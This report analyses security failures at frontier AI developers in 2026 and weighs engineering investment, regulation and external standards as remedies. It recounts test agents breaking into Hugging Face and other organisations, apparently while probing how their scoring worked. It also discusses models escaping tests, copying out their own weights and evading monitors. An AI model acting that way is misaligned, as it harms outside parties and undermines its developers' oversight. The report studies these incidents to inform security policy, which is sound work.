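# Remedies for security failures at AI developers: investment, regulation and standards

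## Security failures at AI developers and three proposed remedies

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. They hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and they run AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Frontier developers have had a number of security incidents, events in which a person or program enters, takes, alters or disrupts systems or information without authorisation. In several of the 2026 incidents, the developer's own software carried out the intrusion.

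People who see this record as a problem disagree about the remedy. Some would rely on the companies to spend more and build better defences. Others want legislators to impose security duties and penalties. A third group favours security standards that outside bodies write and customers can then demand. The failures fall into four kinds (theft by insiders, intrusion from outside, accidental exposure and agent incidents), and a remedy that suits one may do little about another.

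### Theft by insiders

The case with the fullest public record is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice summarised the trial evidence in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the chips, network cards and software in the supercomputers that Google uses to train and run its large models. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own, and told potential investors that he could give them an AI supercomputer by adapting a copy of Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

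On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, compared with a standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026). The court's remaining finding, subject to appeal, is that Ding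 stole trade secrets, not that he did so for the Chinese state. Some later press accounts, including Mint's, still describe the case as it stood in January.

The second insider case is much less settled. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. A trial has yet to decide who put the recorder there and why. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of planting it around 28 September. They also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build it, that his phone held photographs of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms, and that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three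 days before he was due to leave on a one-way flight to Riyadh, according to the prosecution filing that CBS News described in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, a narrower charge than the headlines suggest, and has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing a week later they said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found company trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times reported both statements in *'No spy story'* (2026). They are hard to reconcile, although an engineer may hold trade-secret material without having stolen it. The magistrate judge ordered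 his release on a $1 million bond. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, and KQED listed a hearing on that request for 3 December in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026).

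Both men had building access through their jobs. But Ding's uploads went through the company's network for most of a year, while the recorder was in the room for about two days, if the prosecutors' date is right. An alarm on bulk copying to personal accounts might have caught Ding, but it would not have detected a microphone behind a television.

### Intrusion and accidental exposure

Outsiders have also breached AI developers' security, though the public knows less about how far they got. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of frontier developers, lists two cases. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on the day the company began its limited release.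 The group got in through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

The Mythos case shows how loose the categories are. The people involved were outsiders, but they got in through a supplier with legitimate access, so the case could also be grouped with the insider cases. The kind of access also matters, because closing an account stops someone from misusing a model on the developer's machines, but not from using a copy they have already taken.

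AI developers can also expose sensitive information by accident. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system, which it uses to publish web pages, made information about Mythos Preview public earlier than the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application. The essay treats these lapses as a sign of low baseline security at Anthropic. That is a fair reading, but three incidents in two months could also reflect how closely reporters were watching the company that spring, and nobody has a comparable list for its competitors.

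### Agent incidents

An agent incident is a security incident caused by the developer's own AI system acting outside its instructions. The term became necessary in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

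In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Whatever their aim, the agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems. The extent of the damage is less clear. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy law. They suspected harm to people's data but had not established it.

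Other developers besides OpenAI have had security failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (2026), the lawyer James Dempsey notes reports of similar behaviour by other frontier developers' products, and one count of tens of thousands of incidents. That count presumably includes many small trespasses and a few serious ones, so it can't be compared directly with a count of thefts.

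The developers have admitted these failures, which makes the facts firmer than in the insider cases, but some details are less certain because much of the information comes from the company at fault. Ding's copying of Google's files harmed Google itself, whereas OpenAI's agents, when they entered Hugging Face, harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that falls on people other than the firm that failed.

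### Model weights and why their theft is permanent

Most writing on the security of AI developers is about model weights, although none of the cases above involved a confirmed theft of them. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, using an enormous amount of computing, until the model performs well. Once training ends, they are, for practical purposes, the model. Developers store them as files in data centres full of AI chips and, as Lisa Thiergart noted in her talk *Security* (2025), sometimes still on researchers' own machines.

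Anyone with suitable chips who copies a model's weights can run it. Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on the highest grade of protection for weights, said that the developer has then given away very expensive property, that the thief can remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what.

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card and a company can change a leaked password because each works only while someone else's system accepts it, but stolen weights run on the thief's own hardware. Recovering the file does not help either, since the thief can keep a second copy or pass one on. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer models appear, but its ability to write an attack program, for example, is the same two years after the theft, even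 if defenders have improved in the meantime.

Other secrets share this property, and some are harder to guard. Thiergart pointed to algorithmic secrets, the methods a developer uses to train better models, which may amount to a couple of lines of code. Theft of weights is easier to notice because the files are large. At ten megabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days to leave a building. But an employee can memorize a training method or hear it in a conference room.

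### The five security levels

People usually rate AI developers' security on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in a report on securing model weights. The head of the security firm Irregular co-wrote the report. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways someone might get at weights and estimates how feasible each is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop, and sketches the defences that would roughly achieve each level.

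| Level | Attacker that the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-grade hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The very best of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND's highest security level, SL5, does not guarantee protection, and its definition is worded more weakly than that of SL4. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart the attacker, and an SL5 system as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to do so.

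*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which would mean that they can hold off organised criminals and disloyal staff but not a determined state. The paper reports no audit or test to support this rating. Its closest evidence is a footnote on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company describes two of its own security measures. One, which RAND asks for at SL4, is to let computers run only programs on an approved list. The other, a limit on how fast data can leave, only partly meets SL4 because Anthropic enforces it in the network rather than in hardware.

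Thiergart had given a lower estimate in May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some "at a much lower security point". She said that this was her own estimate and that no company publishes its level. Her work brings her into contact with the companies, which gives her estimate some weight, but she also leads an effort to raise their security, which might make her quicker to see gaps than strengths. Two people using different criteria can differ by half a level, so the two estimates don't establish that developers progressed from below SL3 to SL3 over the year.

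The insider cases are some evidence against a placement at SL3, since an SL3 system should stop insiders, but they don't refute it. Ding took chip and data-centre documents, which a company may guard less closely than weights, and he took them in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI has no sign that Alfozan accessed the weights. The cases do show that a developer's security level, even if measured properly, would describe the protection of only one asset.

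RAND's scale fits agent incidents even less well. Thiergart and *Closing the AI Security Gap* both urge developers to treat their own models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, and the scale does cover that risk. But an agent can enter another company's systems while its own weights stay in place, so a developer could in principle protect its weights to SL5 and still cause an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

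### Three remedies, and one safeguard under each

All the remedies for these failures require engineers to change how a company's systems work. They differ in who decides that the work gets done and in what the company loses if it doesn't do it.

- Engineering investment is money, staff and design work that a firm chooses to put into its own security.
- Regulation is a security or disclosure duty that the law sets, with a public authority's penalties behind it.
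- An external standard is a set of security requirements that someone outside the firm writes, and that the firm takes on by choice, by contract or as a condition of sale.

A developer that wants to restrict access to its model weights might cut the number of employees who can read the files from several hundred to a few dozen, require a second person to approve every copy, and cap the speed at which data can leave the data centre.

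Under engineering investment, a company's head of security asks for budget and staff, and its managers weigh the request against the research it will slow down. Thiergart expects that the strict compartments of government secrecy would reduce AI companies' productivity by more than they could bear. If the managers agree to the request, work can start immediately, with a design that fits the company's own systems, but they can loosen the security just as quickly if a rival pulls ahead. This remedy also includes a company's voluntary public commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra security for its most capable class of models while they are still in development, whether or not it releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details of those extra measures vague or missing. OpenAI can also change the measures, since it wrote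 them itself.

A legislature could instead require developers above a certain size to limit and record access to weights, and to report any theft within a set number of days. An agency would inspect developers and fine those that fell short. The statute might specify the security measures, or it might require "reasonable" security and leave the agency and the courts to decide whether giving several hundred people read access is reasonable. Either way, managers would no longer have the final say on the trade-off. The law under which Ding was convicted is not regulation in this sense, because it punishes the thief and requires nothing of the company he stole from, Google, which was not charged.

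A technical body would write an external standard, perhaps starting from the defences that RAND sketched for each level. (The group that Thiergart co-leads is working on SL5.) Customers such as banks or defence ministries would then refuse to buy from a developer that did not meet the standard. They might require certification, a formal statement that the developer has been assessed and meets the standard, or they might accept self-attestation, a signed statement from the developer itself. A developer that still gave several hundred people read access would lose the contract, but it would not break the law or be fined.

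The last two remedies can be combined. A law may require developers to meet a standard, in which case both remedies should be credited with any success. Security terms that a defence ministry writes into a contract count as an external standard until a law makes them binding. Although a public authority sets these terms, a developer that doesn't want the ministry's business can ignore them, which it could not do with a statute that applied to it.

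## The case for engineering investment

Supporters of engineering investment argue that security depends on practical work. Engineers have to write the program that stops a test agent from reaching the internet, remove several hundred people's access to the weights, and keep patching the servers. A law or standard can require a company to hire engineers, but they still have to work out what to build. Supporters add that developers are well placed to invest, since they have the money and expertise and would lose a very valuable product if someone copied their models.

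Developers often argue for engineering investment, but rarely for that alone. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), wrote that preventing further incidents would take "sustained investment" in alignment, control and security. Anthropic, in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, judged the safeguards it would need for more dangerous models "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Anthropic now also wants an industry-wide mechanism for pacing AI development.

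In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish said that protecting weights from the best state hackers requires no new fundamental science, whereas he thinks that aligning AI systems might. Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, doubted that companies would achieve that level of security on their own.

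Supporters also argue that no rule can require a defence that nobody has built. Anthropic ran into this problem with an early version of its policy, which borrowed numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle germs. The strictest laboratory levels cover particular existing pathogens, but Anthropic's upper levels covered AI systems that nobody had yet made. The company concluded that it would have to start carrying out parts of the policy before anyone could write the rest.

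Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the five security levels, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state's priority operations. If a legislature required Security Level 5 (SL5) next year, no company could comply by buying existing technology.

That is a good argument against prescribing SL5 measures now. It is weaker for the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, however, got out through previously unknown software flaws, which no legislator could have listed in advance.

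Anthropic, at least, has plenty of money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share-listing documents. Much of that may already be committed. The New York Times put the company's ten-year commitments to computing capacity at as much as $807 billion, some of it conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

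### What developers changed in 2026

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, a figure it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The transfer was part of a push that its security team had started in early April, more than three months before the company discovered the July incidents. The team thought that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the transfer together with the training pauses that followed the incidents, which can make it look like a response to them.

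During the push, product teams stopped most work on new features and some researchers left model training to help. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity.

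The effort was large, but it missed the area where the failures happened. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, the tests in which developers measure what a model can do, and especially those run by outside firms. There the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the settings of the test environment.

Once it learned of the problem, Anthropic stopped outsiders' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Its engineers used the time to build a program that spots a model's attempt to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. They had to modify the program for training because the model might otherwise have learned to evade it. Supporters of investment have this sort of detail in mind when they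 say that developers know their own systems best. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

OpenAI stopped more of its work after the Hugging Face break-in. It immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It then applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra.

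OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new requirements, which include stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code. Engineers have designed the networks so that breaking into one component does not give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack these boundaries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest training run until 28 August and was still holding some smaller experiments on 1 September.

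In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Before July, OpenAI had monitored many training runs in a similar way, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the monitoring had been improved with hindsight to recognise this kind of behaviour.

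So both companies already had useful defences but had not extended them to the tests where they were needed. This supports the claim that engineers can close such gaps quickly, but gives less reason to expect that a company will look in the right places before something goes wrong.

### What is known about spending and staffing

Neither company gave a security budget or a total security headcount in its August and September accounts. OpenAI said it had redirected staff but not how many. Anthropic gave a figure of 150 engineers, but that number covers reliability and privacy as well as security, and readers cannot calculate what share of the workforce it represents without the total number of staff.

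The best available benchmark is Anthropic's forecast, in its May 2025 policy, that its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10 per cent of employees to do "security and security-adjacent work". "Security-adjacent" could cover many jobs. ASL-3 aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing model weights, but it excludes state programmes that target the company specifically. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was just him and one colleague, both part-time, and that by early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon.

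Protection against top states would cost far more. Ladish guessed about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that his estimate was not well calibrated. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, so its operating expenses were about $17 billion. A third of that is about $5.7 billion for six months. More than half of the spending went on computing and infrastructure, so 5–10 per cent of the staff is probably a much smaller commitment than 5–10 per cent of the budget.

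OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though the share varies a lot between tasks. The company also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum.

### A national sprint towards SL5

Nevo would also emphasise building defences but have the US government pay for much of the work. He proposes that the White House coordinate a research sprint of two to three years to develop ways to reach SL5.

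He gives two reasons why private firms might not fund it. The first is an externality. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in an AI system to exploit during a war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The second is competition, since a firm that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

| Area | Work that the sprint would fund | Suggested lead bodies |
|---|---|---|
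| Software | Audits of developers' code, tools for rewriting insecure programs, and mathematical proofs that programs behave as specified | National Security Agency; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Equipment that resists tampering and does not leak secrets through stray signals; a map of the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Department of Commerce |
| Personnel | Background screening, tighter limits on access to weights, and help for staff who receive threats | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, with other federal bodies |
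| Facilities | A feasibility study, small pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centres | Departments of Defense and Energy |
| Joint operations | Quarterly mock attacks, including tests with insiders' credentials, and intelligence on foreign threats | National Security Agency, Cyber Command, CIA |

The data centres would take most of the money. Nevo puts their cost at tens of billions of dollars and thinks nobody is likely to build one without government support. The pilots would run only finished models, which is easier to secure than training new ones. The government would own the full-scale sites and operate them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

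Nevo calls the goal "optionality", meaning that the country would have the tools ready in case AI systems became critical to national security, without having to use all of them at once. The research alone therefore need not slow AI development. He leaves open whether developers would later adopt the tools by choice or because the government required it. The plan is not purely one of investment, since his mock attacks come with compulsory repairs. The timetable may also be optimistic, because Ladish, citing RAND's work, mentioned up to five years of research.

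Anthropic has paid for some research of this kind. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 it had built a prototype of an extremely secure research environment, mainly to learn how much productivity its staff would lose. A second prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. The company did not focus on physical security of the same standard. This fits Nevo's expectation that firms will pay for some advanced research but leave the secure buildings to the state, although one company's choice of projects is only weak evidence for it.

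### The objection that a company can change its mind

The main objection is that a company can stop doing whatever it has chosen to do. Anthropic describes its roadmap as "subject to change", and in May 2026 it moved the target date for its advanced prototypes from 15 May to 30 September because it had decided that the people working on them would improve safety more by hardening its existing systems. The decision may well have been right, and a rigid legal deadline could have kept them on the less useful task, but nobody outside the company had the power to refuse the delay.

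In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) rated self-regulation with government help low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that firms would comply, but rated it well for sparing firms any burden. The ratings are judgements that draw on interviews and case studies of other industries, not measurements of AI developers.

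Companies acting voluntarily can also overlook a failure for a long time. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic's earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company did not begin reviewing its test records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Supporters reply that the risk of losses and pressure from customers make a developer keep investing in security. Anthropic reported that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, each brought it at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Such customers can ask hard questions about security and take their business elsewhere. But they have most reason to ask about their own data. A thief who copied a model's weights might leave that data untouched, and the customers lost nothing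 obvious when Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems.

Customers can also push for looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, after complaints about cost and refusals of legitimate requests, Anthropic released updated models that it said would intervene 85 per cent less often in medical and biology questions. Those safeguards prevent misuse rather than theft, and reducing false alarms does not necessarily weaken protection. Developers do not always give in to customer pressure. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work.

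Shareholders may have less influence at Anthropic than at an ordinary company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its investors' interests against those of other people its conduct affects, and its founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. New investors would therefore struggle to force the founders to cut security spending or to increase it.

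The developers' own losses are a stronger part of the reply. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, and OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to its research. Anthropic also warned that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company that cannot insure against an incident has more reason to prevent it. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so other people would bear any damages beyond that. In Nevo's example of a flaw planted for wartime, the developer might also lose nothing for years.

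## The case for regulation

Supporters of regulation start with the externality, which is the harm that a developer's security failure did to Hugging Face and could do to others. A developer's own losses may be much smaller than the harm to others, so supporters conclude that someone outside the firm must be able to require more security than its managers would choose.

Supporters of regulation also point to competition, which Nevo gave as a reason for public funding. Mitch and colleagues wrote that companies have less reason to pay for security if they think their peers aren't paying. Their RAND study cites former employees of AI developers who described a lax attitude to safety and security. Former employees may remember the worst of a company, so these accounts don't show how common the attitude is. But the argument about competition applies to well-meaning companies too, because a legal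 duty would give their managers some assurance that rivals had to do the same work.

A law would apply to reluctant companies as well as willing ones, whereas a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. Mitch and colleagues found that the security plans developers had published differed on how to assess a model's abilities, when to add protection and what protection to add. Other developers had disclosed less, and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time had called fears about advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

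Governments already impose security rules on nuclear power, electricity and health care. Mitch and colleagues noted that in 2025, unlike nuclear and electric power, AI had little precedent for a private firm's security lapse causing serious harm to society. The Hugging Face break-in has since harmed outsiders, though not on the scale of a nuclear accident.

### Developers that have asked for regulation

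Some of the companies that would have to obey such laws support them. Anthropic backed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, when it was a bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

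OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation.

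The request came a month after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and it may have been partly an attempt to reassure regulators and investors. OpenAI had also just built much of what it wanted the law to require, so new monitoring rules would cost it less than they would cost a rival that had not started. The proposal may still be a good one, but OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the rules would be cheap or fair to competitors.

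People with no product to sell make a similar case. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The July incidents involved such non-public uses, because the agents were being tested and not used by customers.

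### What the laws require on security

A legislature can require AI developers to be secure, as the European Union does, or to publish a security plan and follow it, as the three American states with frontier AI laws do. The state laws let each company decide how much to promise, whereas under the European approach a regulator can find a company's protection inadequate even if the company did everything it promised.

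| Law | Developers covered | Security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a plan that covers the protection of unreleased weights | State attorney general; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
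| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but the plan must be "in detail" | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general seeks penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (plan and audit from January 2028) | As in California | As in California | Independent auditor every year; attorney general seeks penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

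#### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its security duty to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning broadly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company providing the model must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

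The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives some content to the vague word "adequate". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the Code as covering cyber and physical security and the risk from insiders. Companies that sign must protect their models against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the models' lives. Under the Code, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, so the requirement can rise as defences improve without a new vote in the European Parliament.

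According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can ignore the Code and show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. But it cannot opt out of Article 55 of the Act, so it could break the law by keeping its model's weights on a poorly guarded server, even if it had not broken any voluntary commitment.

#### California

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The plan must describe ten things, including the developer's cybersecurity practices for stopping insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum for those practices. It also leaves out other secrets, such as the chip designs that Ding copied and the training methods an employee could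 memorise.

Suppose a developer's plan says that no more than fifty employees can read the weights. If the company then gives access to three hundred, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own plan, but there would be no violation if the plan had said three hundred from the start. The company can also raise the limit to three hundred by changing the plan, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

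SB 53 partly answers the objection that a company can abandon its voluntary commitments. The company can no longer drop a commitment quietly, and it must not make materially false statements about whether it follows its plan. But the public might not see the commitment, since the law lets developers redact details to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. Developers must describe the kind of material they remove and keep the full text for five years.

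#### New York

New York came close to requiring AI companies to be secure. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred this to California's approach because the state could act against a company with poor protection, whatever its plan contained.

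New York legislators rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the earlier text with a duty to publish and follow a plan, in nearly the same words as California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

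New York's law still has some advantages over California's. Developers' plans must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and a new office will oversee the law. The office could use its rulemaking authority to make the requirements more demanding without another bill.

#### Illinois

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 315, said in a statement published by the state's Senate Democrats that the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure".

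Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

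The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements, which are mainly to publish a plan and follow it. In the example of the 50 employees, an auditor could find and report the extra 250. If the plan had allowed 300, the auditor could not fail the developer for that alone, although criticism of its internal controls might embarrass it into changing.

#### Gaps that the laws share

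The American laws barely address agent incidents of the size seen so far. They require developers' plans to cover risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, but only if those risks are "catastrophic". That means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall below that threshold. The attorney general could still sue a developer that promised in its plan to isolate its tests and then failed to do so.

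Article 55's cybersecurity clause also fits poorly, because it protects the model rather than the people the model might harm. The Commission would have to rely instead on a separate clause that requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It is debatable whether a break-in at one company counts as a systemic risk at EU level.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A prosecutor might count several violations in one failure, and a lawsuit also takes up a company's time and harms its reputation. Even so, a developer that cared only about the fine would have little reason to delay a training run. The EU maximum is far larger, since 3 per cent of that half-year's revenue alone would be about $490 million.

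### Enforcement so far

No American frontier AI law is known to have led to a penalty for a security failure. New York's and Illinois's laws could not have, because neither takes effect before January 2027. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the first official demands relied mainly on older laws.

The fifteen state attorneys general who suspected breaches of consumer-protection and privacy law asked OpenAI on 3 August 2026 to preserve its records of the incident. Dempsey reports that Alabama's attorney general followed on 20 August with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued his own subpoena on 30 September. Bonta referred to "incidents" in the plural and said he was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly,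 which could include SB 53. Dempsey's 21 October account of the inquiries mentions no fine or settlement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The inquiry had led to no penalty by 30 September.

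The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It can now request information, demand access to models and order a recall. A request for information is an early step to establish facts, not a finding that the developer broke Article 55. There is no public record of a fine under that article.

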